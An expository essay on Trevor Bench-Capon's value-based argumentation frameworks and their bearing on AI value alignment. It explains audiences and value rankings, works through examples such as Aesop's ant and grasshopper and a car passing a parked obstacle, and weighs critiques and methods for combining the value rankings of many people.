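# Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation and AI value alignment: what it offers and where it falls short

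## How does value-based argumentation reach a decision?

Value-based argumentation is a formal method for choosing between conflicting arguments by ranking the values they serve. A value is a social purpose, such as safety or equality, that an action or argument promotes or demotes. The method is chiefly the work of Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024), a British computer scientist who first presented it at a workshop in 2002. His former student Atkinson recounts in *Obituary* (2024) that Bench-Capon wrote a doctorate in philosophy at Oxford, spent six years in the civil service and taught at the University of Liverpool from 1987. In Atkinson and Dunne's *A tribute to Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024)* (2024), Dunne recalls that not everyone welcomed the idea, and Atkinson recalls that people at conferences kept asking what a value was.

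The method bears on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Bench-Capon's papers use the term "ethical agents", where an agent is a program that chooses its own actions. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) want agents that can reason about the values behind a rule. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) asks only for "weakly" ethical agents. Such an agent behaves in a way that people would call ethical in a human being, but its designers choose the values and their priority. Bench-Capon's reason is that people need well-behaved machines now, and machines that work out their own ethics may be a long way off.

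### Audiences and possible futures

The idea of an audience comes from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law. Perelman held that people who oppose each other over a decision usually differ about the ends and how much each end matters, and have not made an error of logic or calculation. An argument therefore has force only for an audience with particular values. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of taxes, which one side wants to raise for the sake of equality and the other wants to lower for the sake of enterprise. The two sides can agree that each other's policies would work, and that equality and enterprise are both good, and still disagree. Bench-Capon had seen this himself as a trainee policy maker, when he prepared arguments for and against proposals. He recalls in *The Long and Winding Road* that the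 argument that convinced the minister was not always the one the minister then used on the public.

In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon build on the philosopher John Searle's notion of "direction of fit" to explain why people can rationally disagree about what to do. Beliefs have to fit the world, and since there is only one actual world with one history, a question of fact has a right answer. When people make decisions, they try to make the world fit their desires. Many futures are possible, and two perfectly rational people with perfect information may want different ones. Values therefore belong in reasoning about what to do, but not in reasoning about what is the case.

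### From attack to defeat

Bench-Capon built on an argumentation framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, so one can draw it as points joined by arrows. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if its members together attack every attacker of that argument. A preferred extension is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and cannot grow without losing one of these properties.

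A framework may have several preferred extensions. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments, and Dung's definitions give no basis for choosing between them. If only one argument attacks the other, the attacked argument is rejected. Bench-Capon called this "coercive". It suits questions of fact, but a choice can depend on preference. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, Sarah cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can dismiss the objection and keep the old car.

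A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) has five parts:

- a finite set of arguments;
- the attacks between them, none of which runs from an argument to itself;
- a set of values;
- a function that assigns one value to each argument;
- the possible audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values by importance.

An audience's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed as defeats. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's, so an attack also succeeds when the two values are the same or the audience has no preference between them. To find out what an audience accepts, one removes the attacks that fail for it and computes the preferred extensions of the remaining framework, as Dung defines them.

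Every audience must rank truth above all other values, and arguments about matters of fact promote truth. In Bench-Capon's example, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin and takes some from the house of another diabetic, Carla. A critic objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life, and the reply is that Carla has plenty of insulin. If the critic could rank life above truth, the reply would fail and the critic could go on insisting on a danger that does not exist, which Bench-Capon calls wishful thinking.

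In a small example of the rule from the 2003 paper, argument A promotes a value called red, and arguments B and C promote blue. A attacks B, and B attacks C.

- An audience that ranks red first lets A defeat B. B was the only threat to C, so the audience accepts A and C.
- For an audience that ranks blue first, A's attack fails. B survives and defeats C, which has the same value, so the audience accepts A and B.

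Both audiences accept A, which makes it "objectively acceptable" in Bench-Capon's terms, while B and C are only "subjectively acceptable".

Each audience here gets exactly one answer, and Bench-Capon proved that this holds quite generally. If an audience ranks all the values without ties, and no cycle of attacks lies entirely within one value, then the audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty.

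Once the failed attacks are removed, the remaining defeats cannot form a cycle. An attack on an argument with a higher-ranked value fails, so from one argument to the next the value can stay the same or drop in the ranking, but it cannot rise. In a cycle, which returns to its starting point, the value could therefore never drop either. Every argument in the cycle would have the same value, which the assumption rules out.

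In a finite graph without cycles, at least one argument has no attacker, since otherwise tracing attackers backwards would eventually lead to an argument already visited. The procedure accepts all unattacked arguments and removes any arguments they defeat. If any others remain, at least one of them now has no attacker left, so the procedure repeats until every argument has been accepted or removed. No step involves a choice, because an unattacked argument belongs to every preferred extension, an argument it defeats belongs to none, and the same holds in each later round. So there is only one preferred extension, and a computer can find it in time proportional to the number of attacks.

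Value-based argumentation needs a strict ranking of values to guarantee a decision, but Bench-Capon's definition allows an audience to leave two values unranked. Attacks between arguments with unranked values succeed in both directions, so two such arguments that attack each other bring back the dilemma that the ranking was meant to settle. His proof uses the least preferred value in the cycle, so it assumes there is one.

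### Accepting both sides of a conflict

The blue-first audience accepts A and B together, even though A attacks B. The definitions allow this because a set is conflict-free for an audience as long as no attack inside the set succeeds.

Amgoud and Vesic (2009), in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, regard this as a defect in some frameworks, including Bench-Capon's. In their example, an expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and the buyer's three-year-old son says that Stradivari did not make it. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert ranks above the child. Both arguments then belong to the same preferred extension, so the buyer believes both that Stradivari made the violin and that he did not.

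The example is not a fair one to use against value-based argumentation in particular. The expert and the child disagree about a fact, and "expert" and "child" are grades of credibility rather than social purposes. Bench-Capon would assign both arguments the value "truth", so no ranking of values would protect the expert's argument from the child's. The buyer would need some other way of weighing evidence, which the method does not provide.

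The general complaint still stands without the example, though. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, point out that deleting a failed attack also deletes the information that the two arguments conflict. They grant that the procedure behaves correctly when every attack runs both ways, and arguments for incompatible actions do attack each other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon model a debate about road deaths in which the government can install speed cameras or educate motorists, and the arguments for the two policies attack each other. Whichever argument has the higher-ranked value defeats the other, and no audience accepts both. The mutual attacks follow from the models that generate such arguments, in which each agent performs exactly one action at a time, so two arguments for different actions by the same agent always exclude each other. Amgoud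 and Vesic object that two-way attacks are often unrealistic, but their evidence concerns arguments built from inconsistent beliefs, not arguments about what to do.

The reply does not cover arguments against an action. In the same debate, the argument that cameras intrude on privacy attacks the argument that cameras save lives, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon include no attack in the other direction. An audience that ranks life above freedom therefore accepts both the argument for installing the cameras, because they save lives, and the argument against installing them, because they reduce freedom. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept this result and call the privacy argument "ineffective", meaning that nothing has defeated it but the government will not act on it. They object that Amgoud and Vesic's alternative does not distinguish such an argument from a defeated one. As Silva and colleagues describe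 it in *Semantics Hierarchy in Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, that alternative in effect reverses a failed attack. In the example with red and blue, B would then defeat A, and the blue-first audience would accept only B.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon have the stronger position on decisions about action. A loss of privacy that people put up with to save lives is still a loss, and a method that left it out would be worse. But keeping such losses in means that a preferred extension lists the reasons that still stand without determining what to do. A machine needs a further rule for choosing which of the accepted arguments to act on, and the 2003 definitions do not include one.

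### Where the arguments come from

A VAF takes its arguments as given. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) generate them using a model that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek devised for systems of several agents. With values added, the model is called an Action-based Alternating Transition System with Values (AATS+V), or, more simply, a value-labelled transition model. It contains a set of states, each with a list of the statements that are true in it, and a set of actions for each agent, with the states in which each action is possible. The agents act at the same time, so a joint action, made up of one action from each agent, leads from one state to the next, and no agent fully controls the next state. For every value, each transition has a plus, minus or equals sign, depending on whether it promotes the value,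 demotes it or leaves it unchanged.

The map then provides arguments for actions in a standard form: in these circumstances, an agent should perform this action to bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal and so promote a value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions that yield the counterarguments, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action demotes some other value, and whether other agents' actions could lead to a different outcome.

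The reasoning has three stages. In problem formulation, someone specifies which actions are possible, what they cause and which values they affect. Next, the agent decides what to believe about its present state and what others will do. Finally, it chooses an action by arranging the arguments in a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) and applying its ranking of values. Beliefs can change the reason for an action without changing the action. In the road-deaths debate, a government that ranks its budget first, then life, then freedom, installs cameras to save lives if it expects drivers to slow down. If it expects them to keep speeding, it still installs cameras, but to benefit its budget.

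### The ant and the grasshopper

In Aesop's fable the ant works all summer to store food while the grasshopper plays. In winter the grasshopper begs for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper dies. Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon built a value-based model of the story, and Bench-Capon and Modgil use a version of it to study how norms might develop in such situations. In their version, each creature chooses in summer to work or to play. If both work, both have plenty in winter and end it with a feast. If only one works, the other must ask for food, and the worker can give it or refuse. If both play, both starve.

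So much for formulation. At the stage of belief the grasshopper has to guess what the ant will do. If it could count on the ant to work and then to share, playing would be safe. It cannot, so the danger stands. Bench-Capon and Modgil derive four arguments for a creature in this position, to which short names are added here:

| Name | Argument | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Do not play, because you risk your life | Life |
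| Feast | Work, because it makes pleasure possible later | Pleasure |
| Fun | Play, because it is pleasant now | Pleasure |
| Toil | Do not work, because it is unpleasant now | Pleasure |

Bench-Capon and Modgil do not say which of these arguments attack which, so we have to assume the attacks. The only two options in summer are work and play, so a reason against one counts as a reason for the other. We therefore assume that Danger and Feast, which favour work, each attack Fun and Toil, which favour play, and that Fun and Toil each attack Danger and Feast.

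If a creature ranks life first, Danger defeats Fun and Toil, and their attacks on Danger fail. No undefeated argument then attacks Feast. The only preferred extension consists of Danger and Feast, so the creature works.

If pleasure is ranked first instead, Danger can no longer defeat anything, but Feast still can, because it has the same value as Fun and Toil. Feast and Fun defeat each other, as do Feast and Toil. This produces two preferred extensions. One contains Fun and Toil, and the creature plays. The other contains Feast and Danger, which survives because Feast defeats its attackers, and the creature works. The ranking cannot break the tie because it places pleasure above life but does not rank pleasure now against pleasure later. The uniqueness theorem does not help either, because the attacks between Feast and Fun form a cycle within one value. Bench-Capon wrote in 2003 that such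 a cycle is a sure sign of flawed reasoning. That seems too harsh here, since the cycle represents an ordinary choice between enjoying oneself today and next winter.

The choice of which arguments attack which can change the result as much as the ranking of values can, though it is less visible. In the speed-camera debate, arguments against an action attack the arguments for it and are not attacked in return. Under that convention, the life-first creature would accept both Danger and Toil, which would leave it no reason to play or to work, although the fable has no third option. The pleasure-first creature would play, with no tie.

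One way to break the tie is to divide pleasure into separate values. Bench-Capon and Modgil later distinguish the bodily pleasure of feasting from culture and from mere frivolity, and a creature that ranks these can choose between the actions. Another way is to measure how far each action promotes pleasure, which they mention but set aside because there is no agreed way to do it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest a third way in the road-deaths debate. If cameras and education would both save lives and either is affordable, they would choose education because it also respects privacy. In the fable, the same reasoning favours work, which respects Danger as well as Feast, so even a grasshopper that valued pleasure above its life would choose to work through the summer.

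## What can people inspect, and whose values decide?

An agent that chooses by value-based argumentation keeps a record of the arguments it accepted and rejected, and of the ranking of values that settled them. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon counts this as an advantage over two other designs when something goes wrong. The first design follows fixed rules. Programmers often build it by deleting the forbidden actions from the agent's options, so the agent may hold no record of the rules. The second scores outcomes with a formula, called a utility function, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Asked to account for a bad result, the first agent can answer only "I obeyed my rules", and the second only "I maximised my expected utility". Bench-Capon objects that these answers explain the behaviour without excusing it. A tax avoider can prove that he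 broke no law, and people still blame him. When people accept or reject an excuse, they usually talk about what someone cared about, which is what a ranking of values describes.

His example is a chess player whose team needs a win. The player can repeat moves for a safe draw, or play on and lose if the opponent finds the best replies. A program that considers only its own game takes the draw, which can be defended by assuming best play. In a VAF, the team's need for a win becomes an argument against repeating moves. The counterargument is that playing on loses against best play, but best play is never certain. Bench-Capon concludes that the agent would take the draw only if it preferred its own record to the good of the team. Anyone who reads the ranking can find that preference and call it selfish, but it might be hard to spot in a utility function that adds up many criteria.

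The comparison is a little unfair, because the two programs do not have the same information. The utility maximiser takes the draw because its designer never thought of team matches. If the designer of the VAF had not thought of them either, there would be no argument about the team, and the agent would take the draw with nothing in its record looking wrong. Bench-Capon answers that someone else can supply the missing argument at the time. This is an advantage, since adding an argument is easier than rewriting a scoring formula. But somebody has to notice that the argument is missing, and they cannot tell that from a list of accepted and rejected arguments.

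Whether the draw looks selfish also depends on which value the framework's builder says the argument for it promotes. If the label is "own record", the draw looks selfish. "Prudence" would fit just as well, because the draw avoids a risk, and Bench-Capon lists prudence among the virtues. A reader who checked only the ranking would condemn an agent with the first label and approve of one with the second, even though the arguments, the attacks and the move would be the same. To audit a decision, one also has to read the arguments, the attacks and the labels, which for a realistic problem are much longer than a ranking of five values.

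Bench-Capon argues from examples and reports no test with users, so whether people understand such explanations better is an open question. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, lists explainability as a strength of virtue ethics, the tradition to which Bench-Capon assigns his design. But its source for this is Bench-Capon's own paper, which it also cites for the "transparent reasoning" of the utility maximisers.

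### Agreement without a shared ranking

Inspection can also show where a disagreement about values makes no difference, because every audience accepts the objectively acceptable arguments. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, use an example with one argument that promotes life and two that promote property, here called L, P1 and P2. P1 attacks L, L attacks P2, and P2 attacks P1. In Dung's original framework this loop leaves nothing to accept. With values, each audience gets an answer:

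- If life ranks above property, P1's attack on L fails. L defeats P2, which was the only threat to P1, so the audience accepts L and P1.
- If property ranks above life, L's attack on P2 fails. P2 defeats P1, which was the only threat to L, so the audience accepts L and P2.

Both audiences accept L. Those who put life first accept it because nothing in the example outranks life, and those who put property first accept it because another argument about property has removed the objection to L. If L is an argument for an action, the two sides can act together without settling their disagreement about values.

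"Objective" acceptance is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, however. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that an argument that nothing attacks is always objectively acceptable. A designer can therefore make a contested argument objectively acceptable by leaving out an objection, without changing the ranking of values. "Every audience" also means only the audiences the designer has listed, which may not include every possible one.

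Computing what a single audience accepts is usually quick, but questions about all audiences are harder. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report a 2004 proof by Dunne and Bench-Capon that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable, meaning that at least one audience accepts it, is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of them quickly. Here a proposed solution is a ranking of values, and the computer checks it by working out what an audience with that ranking accepts. Deciding whether all audiences accept an argument is coNP-complete, and in this case the computer can quickly check a counterexample, which is a ranking under which the argument fails.

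How much this matters depends on the number of values. Eight values allow 40,320 strict rankings, few enough for a computer to try them all, but fifteen allow about 1.3 trillion. Dunne later identified a large class of frameworks in which both questions are easy to answer. He and Bench-Capon also studied "critical" pairs of values, where some audience can accept the argument if the two values are ranked one way, but no audience can if they are ranked the other way. Finding these pairs may be the most useful computation for people in a dispute, because it shows which two values they need to argue about.

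### Which rankings are acceptable?

Some audiences have values that no designer should build into a machine. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that morality may fix only a partial order of values, which would permit several rankings but exclude others. In their extended version of the fable, the ant asks the grasshopper to sing in return for food. They reject any ranking that would let the ant withhold that food when it has enough to spare. They hope this approach allows for differences between societies without accepting every ranking.

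Bench-Capon's tests for unacceptable rankings use the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter, the most basic, through safety, belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. The tests compare one person's needs with another's:

- A selfish agent puts its own need above someone else's more basic need. This is unethical.
- An altruistic agent puts someone else's more basic need above its own. This is what ethics requires.
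- A sacrificial agent puts someone else's need above a more basic need of its own. This goes beyond duty.

When needs are at the same level, agents may normally put their own first. A ranking must specify whose need each item is, as well as which need, for the tests to apply. Two people with five levels of need each give ten items to rank, which allows 3,628,800 strict rankings before the tests exclude any.

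In the fable, the grasshopper's need for food is more basic than the ant's need for a communal feast, which Bench-Capon places at the level of belonging. An ant that refuses to share is therefore selfish by the test, but Bench-Capon does not condemn it, because the grasshopper chose to play all summer and the refusal punishes that choice. He calls this justice and lets each society choose between it and a limited tolerance. A designer who applied the test mechanically would get a different answer from its inventor's.

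It is also unclear what Bench-Capon could say to someone who rejects the tests. He turned to needs because he could find no "knock down argument" for putting the community's survival above one's own pleasure. He points out that Achilles chose glory and an early death, and no one thought the worse of him. Needs are supposed to be a better basis because everyone shares them. But even if Maslow was right about which needs are the most basic, it does not follow that one person's hunger ought to matter more than another person's enjoyment of a feast.

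Bench-Capon mentions a better defence in the same paper: the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea of principles that no one could reasonably reject. A starving person has a stronger complaint against a selfish ranking than a feasting person has against an altruistic one. This supports using the tests to make comparisons between people. But Bench-Capon also uses the hierarchy to show that the grasshopper is wrong to play even when it endangers only itself, and Scanlon's idea doesn't support that use, which would make Achilles wrong too. If someone also rejects Scanlon's idea, a designer can say only that the society in which the machine operates will not tolerate such rankings. Bench-Capon and Modgil ask for little more than that, since their stated aim is for agents' choices to be acceptable to the societies in which they act.

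When several rankings pass, Bench-Capon and Modgil warn against giving every agent the same one, because this would impose the designer's view of morality. They think some diversity may be welcome and may suit agents with different social roles. But the designer would still choose the mix of rankings, and a mix does not help when a single decision binds everyone.

### Arguing about the ranking

When a town decides whether to install speed cameras, a VAF can show what each audience among the residents would accept, but it doesn't determine which audience should prevail. Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that the judges on an appeal court may also rank values differently, and that the majority decides because the majority of a properly appointed court should reflect the prevailing values of its society. The court's authority comes from the judges' appointment and their vote, and a machine has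 no equivalent of either.

Modgil and Bench-Capon try to bring the dispute about rankings into the argument itself by letting an argument attack an attack. In the example with L, P1 and P2, the claim "life matters more than property" attacks P1's attack on L. This claim and its opposite, "property matters more than life", attack each other, and people can support either with further arguments. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that a layered framework like this can be translated into an ordinary Dung framework without changing which of the original arguments are acceptable, so existing algorithms still work.

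The participants then need no ranking at the start, because one can emerge from a game between a proponent and an opponent. Suppose the proponent defends L against P1 by claiming that life matters more than property. The opponent has to reply that property matters more. The proponent then withdraws the claim and uses P2 to defeat P1. The opponent cannot use L to remove P2, because the opponent has just ranked property above life. The proponent has won without committing to any ranking. To defend P1, the proponent has to maintain that life matters more, and the opponent is free to disagree.

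The game shows which value judgement a conclusion rests on, if any, but it cannot make anyone accept that judgement. If the framework includes every possible audience as an argument, each one attacks all the others and has its own preferred extension. People could go up another level and argue about which audience to prefer, as Modgil and Bench-Capon point out, but the same disagreement can reappear there.

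### Combining rankings

Another group of researchers computes a compromise. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, ask each participant for numbers that express how strongly they prefer one value to another and how far each action serves each value. For any one of these numbers, the compromise *s* is the one that minimises

(Σ *wᵢ* |*rᵢ* − *s*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

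where *rᵢ* is participant *i*'s answer and *wᵢ* is that participant's weight. If *p* is 1, the result is the weighted median, which favours the majority and which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian. If *p* is 2, it is the weighted average. As *p* grows, the participants furthest from the compromise count for more, and when *p* is infinite only the largest disagreement matters, which they call egalitarian.

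They applied the method to two values, religiosity and permissiveness, using survey data from 34 European countries. The table gives the combined preference for religiosity, and a number below 0.5 means that permissiveness is preferred.

| Weight of each country | *p* = 1 | *p* = infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| By population | 0.444 | 0.580 |

The egalitarian figure is the same in both rows because the weights drop out of the calculation. It is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22, so the other 32 countries don't affect it. The inputs are also a problem, because a country's "preference" for religiosity is the share of its citizens who call religion important. A country split evenly between the devout and the secular therefore looks indifferent. Lera-Leri and colleagues offer the study only as an illustration of their method, but it best illustrates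 that someone still has to choose *p* and the weights, and that this choice can decide which value wins.

Combining numbers also assumes that people mean the same thing by a value. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) imagine two people who both put security first, but one wants guns to be widely available for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. Their combined value system will rank security first and may interpret it in a way that neither accepts. A VAF couldn't settle the disagreement either, because both sides' arguments promote the same value and no ranking could break the tie, as with pleasure in the fable. Here too, one remedy is to divide the value, and Abia and colleagues suggest separating public security from private security. They also mention forming several agreements instead of one, which more recent work has tried.

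Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. Their algorithm sorts people into groups and fits each group with its own weights for time, cost and comfort. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the choices on average, and three sets matched 84.5%. The gain is small, but the groups seem to reflect real differences between travellers. The group that cared most about time had more than double the average share of business travellers, although the algorithm had no information about the purpose of the trip.

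Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let groups form by negotiation. Each participant has a value system and a limit on how far they will move from it. In every round, participants move towards others whose views are within both parties' limits, but are also drawn back towards their own original views. Links between participants break when their views drift too far apart, and each remaining cluster reaches its own agreement. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy. They obtained between one and 45 groups, depending on the limits. With eight groups, the plan to become the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands came first in one group and last in another.

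Most participants got a result closer to their own views than Lera-Leri and colleagues' single compromise. Much of this improvement was inevitable, because smaller groups fit their members better, and many of the 45 groups had only one member, whose views they fit perfectly. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also derived the limits from the distances between people's views, rather than having participants set their own.

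Several agreements work well for train journeys, because each traveller can take a different route, but a municipality usually has to adopt one energy policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which is possible for some measures but hardly for a plan to supply the whole country. Otherwise people have to vote or deliberate, in a citizens' assembly for example. Abia and colleagues say that deliberation encourages voluntary compromise but is slow and exposed to group pressure. Value-based argumentation could at least reduce the number of questions to settle. If every acceptable ranking of values supports the same action, nobody needs to combine the rankings, and residents need to vote only on questions where the order of values changes the answer.

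## When may a machine break a rule?

Bench-Capon and Modgil want a machine to hold values as well as rules, so that it can detect when a rule no longer serves those values. A designer with an acceptable ranking of values could instead use it once, to write good rules, and build a machine that only follows them. They argue that such a machine would do harm in situations its designer did not foresee.

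### Why rules need exceptions

The argument starts from the purpose of norms. In Britain, cars keep to the left so that traffic can move without collisions, which serves the values of progress and safety. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people work out hard moral questions from first principles and then keep the answer as a simple rule, so that they don't have to think as hard the next time. The rule is easy to use because it leaves out most of the details of the case.

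A designer cannot write every exception into a rule beforehand, because someone can always think of another. AI researchers spent much of the 1980s on rules like "birds fly", which fails for penguins and for a bird with its feet set in concrete. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that fixed rules may be adequate in a closed environment, where a model can cover everything that might happen. On a public road, situations will arise that nobody modelled, and in some of them obeying a rule will damage the value that the rule exists to protect. The agent has to notice when this happens and then choose how to break the rule, since there is often more than one way and some are worse than obeying.

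Neither of the usual ways of building norms into machines allows for this. One is to remove the forbidden actions, as bollards do at the entrance to a park. An engineer can prove that no car will get past the bollards, but the proof covers only the situations in the engineer's model. If somebody has a heart attack in the park, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, and so endanger the people they are there to protect.

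The other design gives the machine a list of rules, sometimes with penalties. An ambulance driver can at least drive past a sign that forbids vehicles. But the sign does not help the driver decide what to do when the duty to keep out conflicts with the duty to help a dying person. A penalty may make things worse by causing the driver to hesitate.

The ambulance is not an ideal example, because everybody foresees it. A town can write "except emergency vehicles" on the sign and give paramedics a key to the bollards. Better rules can deal with any exception that someone has thought of. The case for letting machines break rules therefore depends on unforeseen exceptions, which the machine has to detect even though its designer missed them.

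### A parked car blocks the lane

Bench-Capon and Modgil work through a routine traffic violation. A parked car blocks the lane of a car driving on the left, and another car is coming the other way. Both drivers can stop safely. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions. The values are each driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

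| First driver | Oncoming driver | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Does anything | First driver's progress and safety |
| Stops | Does anything | First driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
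| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

In the first two rows, pedestrians are also at risk if the oncoming car mounts the pavement.

The first driver obeys the law in fifteen of the 25 joint actions and hits the parked car in ten of them. Stopping avoids the crash, but the driver makes no progress. Obeying the law therefore demotes at least one of the two values the law is meant to promote.

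Changing lane makes the oncoming driver wait briefly if that driver stops, and causes a head-on collision if the driver carries on. Mounting the pavement puts an unknown number of pedestrians at risk. Bench-Capon and Modgil think most people would obey the law here and wait. A driver who wanted progress badly enough would change lane and hope the other car stopped.

Without the oncoming car, stopping still demotes progress and mounting the pavement still endangers pedestrians, but changing lane demotes nothing. The driver should therefore break the law by changing lane, however an audience ranks progress and safety. The agent needs no separate rule for an empty road, because the answer follows from the consequences of each action.

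### What a ranking cannot weigh

The case with the oncoming car is harder for the method than it looks. Suppose the agent is sure that the other car will stop. Changing lane then hinders only the other driver's progress, and stopping hinders only the agent's, so neither choice affects safety. If the agent is sure that the other car will carry on, changing lane harms both drivers' progress and safety, and no ranking would justify it. The ranking of safety against progress matters only when the agent is unsure what the other driver will do, and a ranking cannot represent how unsure the agent is.

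Suppose an agent ranks safety first and treats a possible collision as a reason against changing lane. That reason is the same whether the chance of a collision is one in two or one in a billion. The agent will wait as long as any car is in sight, and it should keep waiting even when none is, because a car might come round the bend. Stopping is also risky, since someone could run into the back of it. If the model included that risk, the agent would have a safety objection to every option and could not use its ranking to choose between them.

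Rankings also ignore size. A scratch and a death both demote safety, and ten seconds' delay demotes progress just as ten hours' does.

Bench-Capon and Modgil are aware of the problem. The agent could argue about what is likely, for instance that nobody will be on the pavement at this time of night, or it could calculate expected values. They leave degrees of promotion to later work. In the simplest calculation, *p* is the chance of a collision, *c* the cost of a collision and *w* the cost of waiting. Changing lane is better when

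*p* × *c* < *w*, that is, when *p* < *w*/*c*.

If the designer treats a collision as ten million times worse than waiting, the agent pulls out when the chance of a collision is below one in ten million. If the designer ranks safety strictly above progress, the agent pulls out only when that chance is zero.

The calculation would let the car pass the obstacle, but someone has to decide how many delays are as bad as one collision. The agent has become partly a utility maximiser, the design that Bench-Capon criticised for making priorities hard to find. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that such calculations may be enough for simple scenarios but typically cannot resolve real moral dilemmas. Passing a parked car is about as simple as driving gets, yet even that requires such a calculation. The best defence is that people can inspect and argue about a ratio like *w*/*c* as easily as a ranking. Five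 values on a common scale need only four such ratios, but estimating how much a particular manoeuvre reduces safety is much harder.

### Norms that other people rely on

A driver who pulls out depends on others keeping left, since that rule lets the driver predict where the oncoming car will be. Yet none of the values in the example covers keeping a rule that others rely on. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that the driver who pulls out can normally assume that the other driver will be less reckless. This cannot be true of both drivers, so two machines with the same bold ranking, each with an obstacle to pass, might each assume that the other will stop.

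The method can take some account of this. Bench-Capon and Modgil recognise that agents use norms to know what to expect of one another. When the creatures in their extended fable begin to trade, they add honesty as a value, which keeping an agreement promotes. They rank it just below life, because there is normally some other reason to break an agreement. A car designer could add predictability in the same way. It would count against pulling out in front of another driver, but would hardly matter on an empty road.

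A justified violation can also become a known exception. American courts created one when they let police search cars without the warrant that the Fourth Amendment normally requires. Once an exception is known, people expect it, as drivers already expect others to pull out round parked cars. This works for situations that recur, but the first violation still surprises people, and thousands of identical machines could all make the same surprising choice on the same day, before anyone had recorded an exception.

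### Missing facts, lies and threats

A designer who forgot about ambulances when writing the rules may also leave them out of the agent's model of the world. The traffic model, for example, contains no ambulance and no car behind.

A value-labelled transition model partly answers this, because its designer can often specify the separate elements of a situation without foreseeing every combination, as a rule-writer must. The traffic model has three possibilities for the obstruction, three for the oncoming car and two for the agent's own ability to stop. These make eighteen situations before any collision, and nobody has to write a rule for each. An agent whose model includes illness, vehicles and medical treatment could work out that the bollards should come down, even if its designer had never considered all three together. But an agent whose model doesn't include illness would leave them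 up and detect no error in its decision.

Bench-Capon's other answer is that people can supply a missing argument at the time, so a bystander could tell the machine about the heart attack. But the bystander may be lying to get a van into the park. Every audience ranks truth first, as a safeguard against wishful thinking, so only another argument about the facts can defeat the lie. If the machine has no evidence of its own, the lie succeeds whatever the machine's values are.

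Threats are harder to deal with because they can be true. Suppose the grasshopper comes to the ant's door with a gun and demands food. Refusing may now get the ant killed, which is a new and accurate argument for handing the food over. An ant that ranks its own life above justice gives in, and by the method's standard it has chosen correctly. If the grasshopper knows the ant's ranking, it also knows what to threaten. Bench-Capon and Modgil consider creatures strong enough to take food by force, but they model this by removing the ant's option to refuse, so the ant never has to decide whether to give in.

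A designer could rank justice above the machine's own survival, which many people would want anyway. The grasshopper could then threaten a bystander instead. Ranking justice above the bystander's life as well would defeat that threat, but few people would accept that ranking. Ordinary precautions seem more promising, such as checking a claim with a second source or calling a human operator before doing anything irreversible. These precautions are rules too, and they protect the machine only if nobody can persuade it to break them with a clever argument.

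### When the agent's own ranking is wrong

The reckless driver who pulls out in front of another car applies the method correctly, because the action fits the driver's ranking of values. The tests for acceptable rankings might exclude this one, but they don't help if a machine ends up with a ranking its designer did not intend.

Sensible rankings can also lead to opposite conclusions. In another of Bench-Capon and Modgil's examples, the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing, and then the harvest fails. The ant can keep its word and starve, or break it and let the grasshopper starve. They think either choice can be justified. They quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that taking another's property in urgent need is not really theft, and add that this would equally entitle the grasshopper to steal from the ant.

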